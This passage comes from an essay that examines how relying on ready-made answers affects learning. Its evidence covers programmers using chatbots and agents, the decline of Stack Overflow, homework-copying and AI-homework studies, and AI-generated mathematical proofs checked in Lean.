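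Goedecke objects that people who work faster may learn more overall. Someone who learns 75% as much from each task when using AI would learn as much in total if she completed a third more tasks. The AI group's quiz score was about 75% of the other group's (50% against 67%), but the AI group was nowhere near a third faster. A newer tool might make people that much faster. Even then, the totals would be equal only if partial knowledge of four libraries is worth as much as good knowledge of three, and Goedecke himself suspects that nothing replaces working through code by hand.

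Finally, he asks why the researchers used GPT-4o, which was already old when they ran the study. A better model might have saved more time, but it would not obviously have helped people learn, because GPT-4o could already solve both tasks completely. If people learn by fixing errors, they could learn even less from a model that leaves them fewer errors to fix.

Shen and Tamkin list other limits. Participants took the quiz right after a single session of about an hour, whereas people build up programming skills over months or years. Participants also had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it at work. And the study did not compare the chatbot with help from a colleague, another way programmers have always avoided working things out alone.

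### From snippets to agents

Programmers who copied code from the web still had to find a snippet and judge it. In Acar and colleagues' experiment, people in the Stack Overflow group made an average of 23 searches and visited 53 pages over the four tasks. The search engine's ranking could also mislead programmers when they judged a snippet. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) found that insecure snippets reached Google's top results and that people clicked on them more often.

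Programmers then had to make the snippet fit their own code. Of the 87 visitors whom Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues surveyed, 40 had found that a snippet solved a slightly different problem from theirs, and 39 had found outdated solutions. For example, a programmer might copy a snippet that sorts a list of names when she has a list of customers, each with a name and an address. She has to find the part that compares names and change it to compare the customers' names. She learns something about how the snippet connects to her program, though she may not learn how the sorting works.

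A chatbot that can see her code will do the adapting for her. An agent, an AI system that carries out many steps by itself, can do nearly all the rest. It finds the right file, writes the code, runs the program, reads any error and tries again. Shen and Tamkin think their control group learned about Trio from such errors. They expect agents to reduce learning more than their chatbot did, because people using one do not have to think about what to ask at each step.

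In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a popular tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust. Zig leaves programmers to release the computer's memory by hand, and mistakes with this had caused many crashes. Rust catches many such mistakes before a program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that translating Bun's 535,496 lines took 11 days and estimates that a small team would have needed a full year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and he had early access to the model.

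Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the process on 3 files before applying it to all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once, and two other copies checked each piece of code for bugs. When the copies began to interfere with each other's work, Sumner had the instructions changed. He relied heavily on Bun's existing tests, which make about a million checks and do not depend on the language Bun is written in.

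At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so nobody could have read the code as it appeared. Sumner read samples of the output, and when he found a problem he usually corrected the process instead of the code. The result seems to work. Willison (2026), a programmer, examined the installed files of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found signs that it already runs on the Rust version.

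Sumner began Bun in 2021 by translating another programmer's code into Zig, line by line and without AI. That wasn't very original either, but it took active thinking and taught him things that he used in 2026. For example, it convinced him that translating everything at once works better than going piece by piece, so he did the same in 2026. He also knew Bun's design in detail because he had spent a year writing the first version himself.

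Bun shows that an expert can now delegate far more than a snippet ever allowed, but it does not show that someone without such experience could manage the same project. The average block of code on Stack Overflow was 12 lines long, according to Baltes and Diehl, so Bun is about 45,000 times that size. The project is also unusually suitable for delegation because it has a working original to copy and thorough tests. A programmer building something new would have to decide what the software should do, and could not check the result against an older version.

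### What happened to Stack Overflow

Programmers now ask very few questions on Stack Overflow. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives monthly counts from the site's public database. They peaked at 207,204 in March 2014 and had fallen by 99.3% by July 2026. The true fall is probably steeper, because the database leaves out deleted questions and older questions have had more time to be deleted. The counts also don't measure how many people still read the old answers.

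AI cannot explain the whole decline. Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the number of questions was already falling before ChatGPT, and that a strike by the site's moderators in 2023 complicates the later figures. Some new users also found the site unfriendly. But the fall became much faster after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The annual number of questions fell by 39% between 2016 and 2022, from about 2.18 million to 1.34 million, and then by 92% between 2022 and 2025, to about 109,000.

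*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) offers better evidence about the cause by comparing Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with forums for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then worse at. It estimates that ChatGPT's release reduced weekly posts on Stack Overflow by 16%. The estimate covers only the first months after the release, when the models were much weaker than they are now.

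When a programmer asks a chatbot, nobody else benefits from the answer. Earlier kinds of copying did not have this effect. A programmer who copied a snippet from the web left the original online for the next person, even if she gave no credit. If she could not find an answer, she had to ask in public, and everyone with the same problem could later read the reply.

The loss may also affect chatbots, because their developers trained them partly on Stack Overflow. *SOSecure* (2025) reports that LLMs wrote code with significantly fewer vulnerabilities when they could also draw on relevant discussions from the site. A library released in 2027 will have few such discussions, if any.

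AI systems may not need online answers as much as people did. They can read a library's documentation and code, and agents can run a solution to see whether it works. Google has opened a service that gives AI systems access to about 40 million pages of documentation. However, running the code would not have exposed the insecure solutions in Acar and colleagues' experiment, because they all worked. Warnings about that kind of mistake often come from people who have made it, and they now have less reason to post those warnings where others, or an LLM, could find them.

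## Homework answers

Teachers set homework for the practice, so a student who copies an answer gets only a mark, whereas a programmer who copies a snippet usually gets what she wanted, a working program. Relying on other people's answers should therefore harm learning in homework if it does so anywhere, and researchers had found signs of such harm long before chatbots.

### Copied physics homework at MIT

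Students in introductory physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did their homework in an online system that recorded when they opened and answered each problem. Palazzo, Lee and colleagues (2010) used these records to detect copying in *Patterns, correlates, and reduction of homework copying*. According to Science News' *Homework makes the grade*, the team had data from four terms and found three clusters of students. One group solved problems about ten minutes after opening them, and another answered a day or two later. The third typically answered correctly in about a minute, too little time even to read the question. The system showed one problem at a time, so these students could not have worked out all the answers beforehand and typed them in together.

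About 10% of the students copied more than half of their homework, about 40% copied between a tenth and a half, and the rest copied less. By the end of the semester, the heaviest copiers scored almost two letter grades below students who copied little. MIT News' *Homework copying can turn As into Cs, Bs into Ds* reports that students who copied over 30% of their problems were more than three times as likely as the others to fail, although both groups started with equal ability in maths and physics.

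There is good evidence that copying caused part of the copiers' decline. It isn't proof, because no one assigned students to copy, and copiers may have done badly for other reasons, such as losing interest in physics. But over the semester, their scores fell by 2 SD relative to other students on exam problems that called for algebra, like many of those they had copied, while their scores on tests of physics concepts improved about as much as everyone else's. Students who had simply stopped working would probably have fallen behind on both. Lee also points out that copiers did learn the topics on which they had done their own homework.

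Copying was three times as common after the midterm exams as in the first three weeks, and Palazzo said students needed about three weeks "to establish their networks". Most copiers seem to have been short of time. Two nights before the deadline, they had done only about 15% of an assignment, while other students had done half. MIT later moved one course from lectures to smaller, more personal classes, changed the software to make copying harder, and replaced pass-or-fail marking with letter grades in another course. Over three years, the share of copied problems fell from about 11% to less than 3%, and fewer students failed.

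Students who do their homework without copying can also do badly in exams. *The benefits of completing homework for students with different aptitudes* (2013) found that completing homework seemed to hurt weaker physics students at the US Air Force Academy. The researchers suspected copying, since some students had taken solutions from the internet. They removed everyone with a homework completion rate above 90% and repeated the analysis, but found no evidence that copying was the reason. Hardly any of the weaker students had worked fast enough to count as regular copiers by the standard used at MIT.

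### Answers from Google

In 2020, Arnold Glass and Mengxue Kang of Rutgers University published a study of 2,433 students who had taken 12 lecture courses since 2008. Science News for Students' *You should guess answers to your homework before searching online* describes the homework. The day before each lesson, students answered online questions about material they had not yet covered, such as whether newborn babies see in black and white. They answered similar questions in class a week later and again in the exam. Repeated testing normally helps people remember, so the students should have done best in the exam.

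In 2008, 14% of students did worse in the exam than on their homework, and by 2017 that had risen to 55%. Many were getting excellent marks on the first set of homework questions, which covered material they hadn't been taught yet.

The share of students who failed to benefit from their homework, for whatever reason, rose from 14% to 55%, though people sometimes cite these figures as the share who copied. Glass and Kang asked students about copying only in the last two years, and relied on self-reports. Students who said they looked up answers tended to do better on homework than in the exam, but Glass called this "not a huge effect" and there were exceptions in both directions.

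Glass blames smartphones, which became common over the same period. He says in Rutgers' *A Quick Google Search May Help Homework but Harms Grades* that there is no plausible alternative. Sean Kang, an expert on learning at the University of Melbourne who was not involved in the research, suggested to Science News for Students that students may instead have become overconfident, studied less or been interrupted more. Smartphones could also cause some of those interruptions, so even if Glass is right to blame them, looking up answers may not be the whole explanation.

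Good homework followed by poor exams, the pattern that now worries teachers, was therefore common at one university five years before ChatGPT came out. The evidence that copying caused it is weaker than the evidence from MIT, where the records showed which students had answered too fast.

### Practising with GPT-4

The best-known experiment on AI and homework-style practice took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues worked with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty maths classes, and their paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, appeared in a journal in 2025. Hamsa Bastani says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* that they ran the study partly because teachers were worried about students copying homework answers.

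Each class had four 90-minute sessions in three parts:

1. A teacher went over a topic and solved examples on the board.
2. Students worked through practice problems. A third of the design's three groups had only the textbook and their notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. The remaining group had GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions and advice from teachers, and instructions to give hints without giving away the answer.
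3. Everyone took an exam with no books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

The table gives the control group's average scores, and those of the other groups after adding the estimated effect of each chatbot:

| What students had during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Textbook, notes and GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
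| Textbook, notes and GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, relative to the control group's scores. The exam loss was about 5 marks out of 100, or 0.19 SD. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and did not significantly change exam scores. Students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better.

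Bastani and colleagues think GPT Base harmed students mainly because they relied on it instead of practising. The chatbot was also often wrong. When the researchers repeatedly asked it "What is the answer?", the students' most common message, it answered correctly only 51% of the time. But the harm was not significantly larger on exam problems where the chatbot had tended to make logical mistakes with the matching practice problem, which is why the researchers don't think its errors were the main cause. If so, a current model that answers school maths correctly would not remove the harm, and students might rely on it more.

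The control group had an older source of help, a textbook, which explains a method but leaves the student to work out the answers. To find out whether using GPT Base was worse than copying, the researchers would have needed a fourth group with a solution sheet. That group might well have scored higher in practice than the GPT Base group, since the sheet would always have been right, and might have done just as badly in the exam.

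### Twenty-seven thousand students in China

Short experiments cannot show what happens when students use AI as they please for months. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) covers 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. The local education authority supplied 30 months of marks from homework and monthly closed-book exams, and an online platform recorded how long each assignment took. In a June 2025 survey, students reported whether they used AI and when they had started. About 80% said they used it.

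The researchers compared the change in each student's marks after she started using AI with the change over the same months among students who never used it. They set the average mark before AI at 100. If a student's mark fell from 100 to 83 while the marks of comparable non-users rose from 100 to 103, the estimated effect of AI would be a fall of 20 points.

Six months after students started using AI, their homework marks had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45, but their monthly exam marks had fallen by 20%. Scores on the national entrance exams for high school and college fell more slowly, and were down by 24% and 18% respectively among students who had started using AI at least two years earlier. This makes sense because those exams cover several years of work, some of it from before the student used AI.

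Most of the loss was among students who seemed to hand their homework over to AI. Of those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than the fastest non-users. They got high homework marks and very low exam marks. Strömberg and colleagues infer outsourcing from this combination of speed and marks, without having seen what the students typed into a chatbot, much as the MIT team inferred copying from answers that arrived too fast.

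The losses were largest in social science subjects, at 27%, and smallest in Chinese, at 9%. Students who had been in the top third before AI lost more than those in the bottom third (24% against 16%), perhaps because they had been getting more out of their homework. Students who used AI for up to an hour a week lost 5%, and those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%.

### Is a fall of 1.4 SD believable?

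The 20% fall in average exam marks is 1.4 standard deviations (SD). On a bell curve, that would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* calls the study careful and rigorous, and the effect extraordinarily large for education research. It compares the effect with a gain of 0.31 SD from AI tutoring in Nigeria.

The fall is large in standard deviations partly because the researchers averaged each student's marks over seven to nine subjects. These averages vary less from student to student than marks in one subject do, because someone who is weak in physics may be strong in English. The same fall in marks therefore equals more standard deviations. In maths alone, the fall was 22%, or 0.84 SD, which would take an average student to about the 20th percentile.

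That is still more than four times the loss of 0.19 SD in Turkey. Strömberg and colleagues point out that the two studies found similar percentage falls, 17% in Turkey and 20% in China, but this is only weak evidence that the results agree. The Turkish students found the exam hard and averaged only about 32 marks out of 100, so 17% of their average was a small number of marks compared with the differences between students. In China, 20% of the average was large compared with the differences between students there.

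The effect is also surprisingly large for such a small change in study time. Students who outsourced their homework saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, about 5% to 6% of their study time. The researchers reply that an hour of practice teaches more than an hour of other study. They add that these students probably outsourced smaller tasks too, and may have understood less in class because they had not practised earlier material. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not measure them.

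Another doubt is that students chose whether and when to start using AI, so something else may have both led them to start and lowered their marks. The World Bank article gives the example of parents leaving home to find work, which is common in parts of China and is known to set children back at school. Strömberg and colleagues answer that AI users and non-users had almost identical marks before the users started, and that only five students in the whole sample had a fall that large without using AI. Large falls were just as rare among non-users in 2022 and 2023, when few students used AI, so the number probably isn't low just because students in trouble turned to AI. The World Bank article concludes that such troubles can't fully explain the fall in marks, although the true effect of AI may be somewhat smaller than the estimate.

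The starting dates are a weaker point. Students reported them from memory in 2025, and although teachers told them to check when they had registered for each tool, nobody confirmed that they did. Students who said they started in autumn 2022 had already lost about 25% by early 2023, more than later users lost after the same number of months. Yet ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022 and was banned in mainland China, and according to the study, the tools available that September were more limited than later ones. It is hard to see how these students outsourced so much homework so early, so either some of the dates are wrong or something besides AI lowered their marks.

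The direction of the result is easier to believe than its size. It agrees with the Turkish experiment, and students who used AI more lost more. The estimated loss after five months of use shrank over time, to about 16% by June 2025, so students or teachers may have been adapting. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay on the study, argues that the trend is unlikely to continue, because agents that can complete whole assignments are now marketed to students.

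### Word problems and graph problems

A third study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), used records from ALEKS, an online maths platform with more than four million students a year, and does not depend on students choosing to use AI or remembering when they started. It compares word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem, such as one about mixing two solutions, into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem requires her to read a plot and move points or lines on the screen, so there is no text to paste. If AI has changed how students work, the change should show up mainly in word problems.

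The study had four steps:

1. **Study time.** The researchers compared the time students spent on each type of problem in 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025. After ChatGPT came out, college students' time on word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter relative to graph problems, which adds up to 26.9% over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds in Grade 5.
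2. **Supervision.** They then looked at a test that more than 400 colleges use to place students in maths courses. Some students take it at home and others under supervision. Without supervision, the time spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems. Under supervision, it did not fall at all.
3. **Knowledge.** Students can practise on the platform and retake the placement test. In supervised retakes, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems.
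4. **A check.** In unsupervised retakes, the same odds rose by 85%.

If students used to get 80% of word problems right, the odds of a correct answer were 4 to 1. Cutting those odds by 25% makes them 3 to 1, which means 75% of answers are right. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes a fall from about 80% to 60%, but that would cut the odds by more than 60%.

The comparisons rule out most other explanations. Gaps in learning from the pandemic should have affected graph problems too. A decline in reading ability might harm only word problems, but it would not make students better at them when unsupervised. The effect of faster computers or a redesigned website would not disappear under supervision.

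However, Rismanchian and colleagues never observed anyone using AI, so they infer it from the pattern. The study times and test results come from different groups of students, so the researchers can't follow any individual from a rushed word problem to a wrong test answer. The result on knowledge is also much less precise than the result on time. To avoid questions that the software had chosen to suit each student, the researchers used only those it had assigned at random, which left 6,698 answers from supervised tests. The true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has been an intern there. It isn't obvious that the company gains from evidence that students learn less from its platform than they used to, but other researchers should check the result.

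This study is more useful than the experiments for judging what is new. In 2019, students could already copy word problems from classmates or look for solutions online, so the change after 2022 is relative to whatever copying went on before ChatGPT.

### Giving up sooner

Students who get answers from AI may also become less willing to struggle with the next problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which includes the experiment with SAT reading problems, tested this in randomised trials with 1,222 people in all. People who used AI did better while they had it. Once it was gone, they did worse and were more likely to give up than people who had never had it.

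Grace Liu, the first author, and her colleagues suggest that AI teaches people to expect immediate answers. A human tutor will sometimes refuse to help so that a student has to think, but a chatbot almost never refuses. Liu told Live Science, in *10 minutes is all it takes*, that the concern is about "desirable difficulties", struggles that feel unproductive but build skill over time.

If this is right, AI could do more harm than depriving a student of practice on one problem, by making her less patient with later ones, including those she does alone. But the trials measured people just after they lost their help, when some may have been annoyed or felt that the task was no longer worth the effort. Showing that they became less persistent in general would take a much longer study.

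### When students did not learn less

Some AI users in the Chinese study still spent between 50 and 65 minutes on an assignment, about as long as many non-users, and got about the same exam marks as non-users. Their homework marks were higher, which suggests that they did use AI for homework. They had been average students before, so they were not simply cleverer than the rest.

According to *The 50 Percent Problem*, the Google researcher Blake Richards argued that AI is not really to blame, because users who study for as long as non-users do just as well. The essay replies that this sets aside the study's main finding, because most users cut their study time. It also reports, citing Strömberg, that after five months of use only four students still spent more than 65 minutes on an assignment.

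The result suggests that AI harmed students by replacing practice, and that chatbot explanations did no harm in themselves. But it doesn't show that a typical student would be fine if made to spend an hour on homework with a chatbot open. The students who kept working may have had stricter parents or known better how to use AI for learning, and the study could not distinguish between these explanations.

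In one experiment, students with ordinary AI tools learned more than students without them. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an analytical essay under supervision, some with AI and some without. Those with AI scored 0.27 SD higher on a knowledge test that everyone then took unaided. The gain lasted at least a week, although the essays the AI group wrote without help were not much better.

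*The 50 Percent Problem* dismisses this experiment because two sessions a week apart do not resemble the way most students use AI. That cannot be the only reason for the different result, since the Turkish study also used short sessions and found a loss. The tasks may matter more. When students ask a chatbot about a new topic, they read facts and explanations that will help in a test on that topic, whereas the answer to one equation does not help them solve the next.

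Chatbots designed as tutors have done better still. Strömberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Greg Kestin's team at Harvard, in which first-year physics students learned more in less time from a purpose-built AI tutor than from an active class with a teacher, which is a demanding baseline. But Harvard students are unusually motivated, and students who used GPT Tutor in Turkey only avoided a loss. Such tutors are already free or cheap in China, but most students in the study preferred tools that gave them the answer.

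Some of the more enthusiastic claims call for caution. Futurism reports that Springer Nature retracted a widely shared paper on ChatGPT's benefits for learning nearly a year after publishing it, because discrepancies undermined the editor's confidence in the analysis.

### Why surveys of cheating show little change

Rismanchian and colleagues summarise two surveys of school students, which found that the rate of self-reported cheating was already high before ChatGPT and has stayed about the same since. One might expect more students to admit to cheating if AI has made copying so much more common.

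This seems to support the argument that little has changed, but such surveys measure cheating poorly. At MIT, an anonymous survey showed about a third less copying than the computer records did. In an earlier study of 70 undergraduates by Rismanchian and others, more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it. Some students may also not consider asking a chatbot cheating, especially if their teacher has never said it is.

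The surveys could be accurate without contradicting the other studies. A student who copied one assignment from a friend in 2019 and one who gives all her assignments to a chatbot in 2026 may both tick "yes" when asked whether they have cheated. The share of students who cheat would then stay the same while the amount of practice they miss grows.

### A new mechanism or a cheaper one?

In all of these cases, students probably do badly when they have to find an answer alone because they got earlier answers without doing the work that would have taught them how. The copiers at MIT took answers from one another, and many students in China apparently take them from a chatbot. Rismanchian and colleagues similarly write that AI hasn't changed the incentives to cheat but has made it much easier to act on them. They call the result cognitive surrender and contrast it with using a calculator, but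 the term applies equally well to a student who pastes in a classmate's solution.

Getting homework answers has become much easier. A student at MIT had to know someone who had finished the assignment and was willing to share it, which is why copying took weeks to get going. A student using Google needed someone to have posted the answer. A student using a chatbot needs neither, and can get an answer to a question the teacher made up that morning. In 2020, Glass advised teachers to set questions that Google couldn't easily answer, such as asking students to explain a passage in their own words. That was sensible at the time, but chatbots can answer such questions too.

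Easier copying seems to have turned a habit of some students into the usual behaviour of many. Before AI, about a tenth of the MIT students copied more than half of their homework. In the Chinese study, half of those who had used AI for more than five months finished so quickly that the researchers classed them as fully outsourcing their homework. The two studies differ in country, age group and method, so this comparison is rough. A better comparison is with the non-users in the Chinese records, hardly any of whom finished in under 50 minutes on average. Wholesale copying was apparently rare there until students had AI, though averages could hide the occasional copied assignment.

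None of these studies compares students who copied from AI with students who copied the same answers from a classmate or a solutions sheet. They can show that students miss more practice than before, but not that copying an answer from AI does more harm than copying it from somewhere else. If students with an answer key did as badly in a later exam as students with a chatbot, AI would differ from older ways of copying only in degree.

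Some of the old remedies may still work. MIT reduced copying by changing its courses, without having to catch individual students, and supervision removed the change in working speed on ALEKS. Problems that are awkward to paste into a chatbot also help for now, but Rismanchian and colleagues expect this to become less reliable as agents learn to operate a web browser for the student. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that parents and teachers monitor how long students spend on homework instead of their marks, because among AI users with above-average homework marks, better homework now goes with worse exam results. Students could still make it look as if they had spent longer by waiting before handing in a chatbot's answer.

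## Mathematical proofs taken on trust

Research mathematicians have long relied on theorems whose proofs they have not read, even though a reader can in principle check a proof without a laboratory or an archive. Unlike students doing homework, who redo what other people have already done, these mathematicians are supposed to find something new.

### Quoting theorems without reading the proofs

William Thurston, who later won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, learned to take proofs on trust as a graduate student at Berkeley. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he describes finding that every field has theorems that people use without proving them. Newcomers pick up some idea of the proofs from colleagues and can then quote the same theorems and cite the same papers, without necessarily reading those papers in full. Some well-known facts had no written source.

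At first this made him suspicious. But when he asked about a result, people could explain it or send him to someone who could, and they generally knew which published theorems were false. Hardwig's chain of trust worked because it led to a person with the evidence.

Other mathematicians soon relied on Thurston in the same way. He proved that a large class of three-dimensional spaces can be broken into pieces with a regular geometry, and others quickly began to quote the theorem and build on it. They accepted it based on the existing documentation, their belief in him and the opinions of experts he had talked to. Few worked through the harder parts of his notes until much later. He says people sometimes want a result only "so that they can quote it and rely on it".

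Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained in 1993 that Thurston's proof "was never fully published". In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, they call him "a mathematician of extraordinary power" who should be careful about assuming that others can manage with informal explanations. Thurston's essay is also one person's account, and *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote it often forget he was defending his own work. He says himself that written proofs matter more in algebra than in geometry. Still, neither side disputes that mathematicians used the theorem before they had a full proof in print.

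### The classification of finite simple groups

For some theorems, reading the whole proof was hardly practical. One example is the classification theorem, which lists all the finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that people can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into "simple" groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The finite simple groups fall into several infinite families, apart from 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

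Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Thurston estimated that specialists need a few hours, or perhaps days, to understand a paper of 15 or 20 pages. At 20 pages a day, reading the classification would take about three working years, and nobody is a specialist in all of it. Mathematicians announced that the proof was complete in 1983, but filling one large gap took until 2004 and required another 1,221 pages.

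In October 2026, Axiom, a company that develops AI for mathematics, announced that dozens of AI agents had translated the proof into computer-checkable code in 24 days. The agents found a mistake in the process. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, it was a false claim in the argument of a 1986 paper by Walter on the "unbalanced group theorem", one of the main steps in the classification. Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem itself is true, and Axiom's team found another way to prove it with the help of Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification.

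For about 40 years, anyone who relied on the original proof of the classification relied on a faulty step. Walter was an expert who had done the research himself, but he made a mistake that few people were in a position to notice.

### The four colour theorem

According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries always differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer. In outline, the proof goes like this:

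1. Suppose that some maps need a fifth colour, and take one with as few countries as possible.
2. Appel and Haken showed that this map must contain at least one of a long list of arrangements of countries.
3. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that the map could be reduced to a smaller one, and that anyone who could colour the smaller map with four colours could do the same for the original.
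4. The smaller map has fewer countries than the smallest exception, so four colours are enough for it. They are then enough for the original too, which contradicts the first step.

The list had well over a thousand arrangements, too many for anyone to realistically check by hand. The proof caused a good deal of controversy, which Thurston thinks had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. In his view, people wanted to understand a proof for themselves as well as know that the theorem holds. He is interpreting other people's motives, and some of them may have distrusted the program.

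The episode supports his essay's main claim, that mathematicians succeed when they help people "understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics". He compares a pile of theorems to a printout of the first 10,000 primes, which people new to computers often make and then find they did not really want.

A mathematician can use the classification of finite simple groups in a proof without having read its proof, and still want to understand why her own theorem is true.

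### What a proof checker guarantees

Axiom used Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians, and uses it mainly for Mathlib, its large library of already checked mathematics. Lean's kernel, which does the checking, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems.

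If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the theorem as written in Lean follows from the axioms. But that may not be the theorem people have in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. This is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as properly written, although it would reject any attempted proof.

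A person who knows Lean would spot this mistake at once, but longer statements are much harder to check. Axiom's statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it, presumably because a statement with the wrong list of groups would probably have been unprovable.

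Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines of Lean, his computer ran out of memory. He refused to comment on the proof until he had seen it run, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most mathematicians will have to trust someone like Buzzard to tell them that the check worked.

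The kernel can also contain bugs, and AI agents are good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that after two investigations of such bugs in August 2026, Lean's developers gave users four additional kernels for rechecking proofs. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of these under close human supervision and proved it consistent, and the official kernel checked that proof. The same bug is unlikely to let a false theorem past all the kernels, so a Lean proof that passes them all is probably more reliable than a published proof that a couple of referees have read.

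None of this explains why a theorem is true. The programmer Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, writes that once the statement is right, the contents of the proof are in theory irrelevant and "only its existence matters". For example, the first n odd numbers always add up to n × n. Lean would accept a page of clumsy algebra as proof, or a proof based on drawing the odd numbers as L-shaped rows of dots, each wrapped around the one before. The drawing also shows where n × n comes from, because the rows build up a square.

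In principle, people could learn why a theorem is true by reading the code, since it includes every step. But Axiom's agents wrote about 43.1 million lines for the classification. Reading one line a second without a break would take more than 16 months, and understanding them would take longer.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

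OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three, and therefore a construction that the other two used. Mistakes spread the same way in human mathematics when people build on a theorem that turns out to be wrong.

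None of the three came with Lean code. About 45% of the manuscripts did, but the code does not always cover the main result. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main result, but a reader who assumes that a whole paper is correct because it has Lean code could be wrong.

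Seven mathematicians and computer scientists who are generally optimistic about AI wrote *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They find "astonishing and important mathematics" in the release, but describe most of the write-ups as impenetrable. They give a similar verdict on OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The Lean proof seems to leave little doubt that the solution is correct, but the version in ordinary language is "mostly incomprehensible".

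This does not have to happen when AI finds a proof. The same group praises OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, and Anthropic's on the Riemann zeta function, because both contributed to understanding and other mathematicians then built on them. In *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), mathematicians advising OpenAI call the 722 papers "the beginning, not the completion". That seems fair, but OpenAI has left much of the remaining work to people who did not ask for it.

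### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, a month before that release, 25 Fields Medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which one of them, Terence Tao, posted on his blog. They accept that LLMs can now solve major open problems. They object that AI companies treat such problems as a benchmark, whereas for mathematicians, solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

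They say that a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified it, until ideally a student could learn it from a textbook. They fear that companies will announce solutions faster than anyone can discuss and simplify them, often without crediting earlier work, and that ideas will no longer pass from person to person. They also point out that supervisors give students problems to develop their skills. The declaration also says that AI could speed up genuine understanding, so it is not a call to keep AI out of mathematics.

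Thurston's early career offers some support for this fear, though it didn't involve AI. He proved theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, faster than he could write them up, and the papers he did write assumed a lot of background. Within a couple of years, people were advising one another not to enter the field because he was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it. Thurston thought plenty of interesting questions remained. By 1994, he believed few mathematicians understood the subject as well as people had at its height.

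When he worked on three-dimensional spaces, he instead spent his time explaining his way of thinking, published theorems more slowly, and left some for others to prove. The field thrived. This is his own explanation of what happened in two fields, but it suggests that unexplained answers do more harm than a powerful problem solver does.

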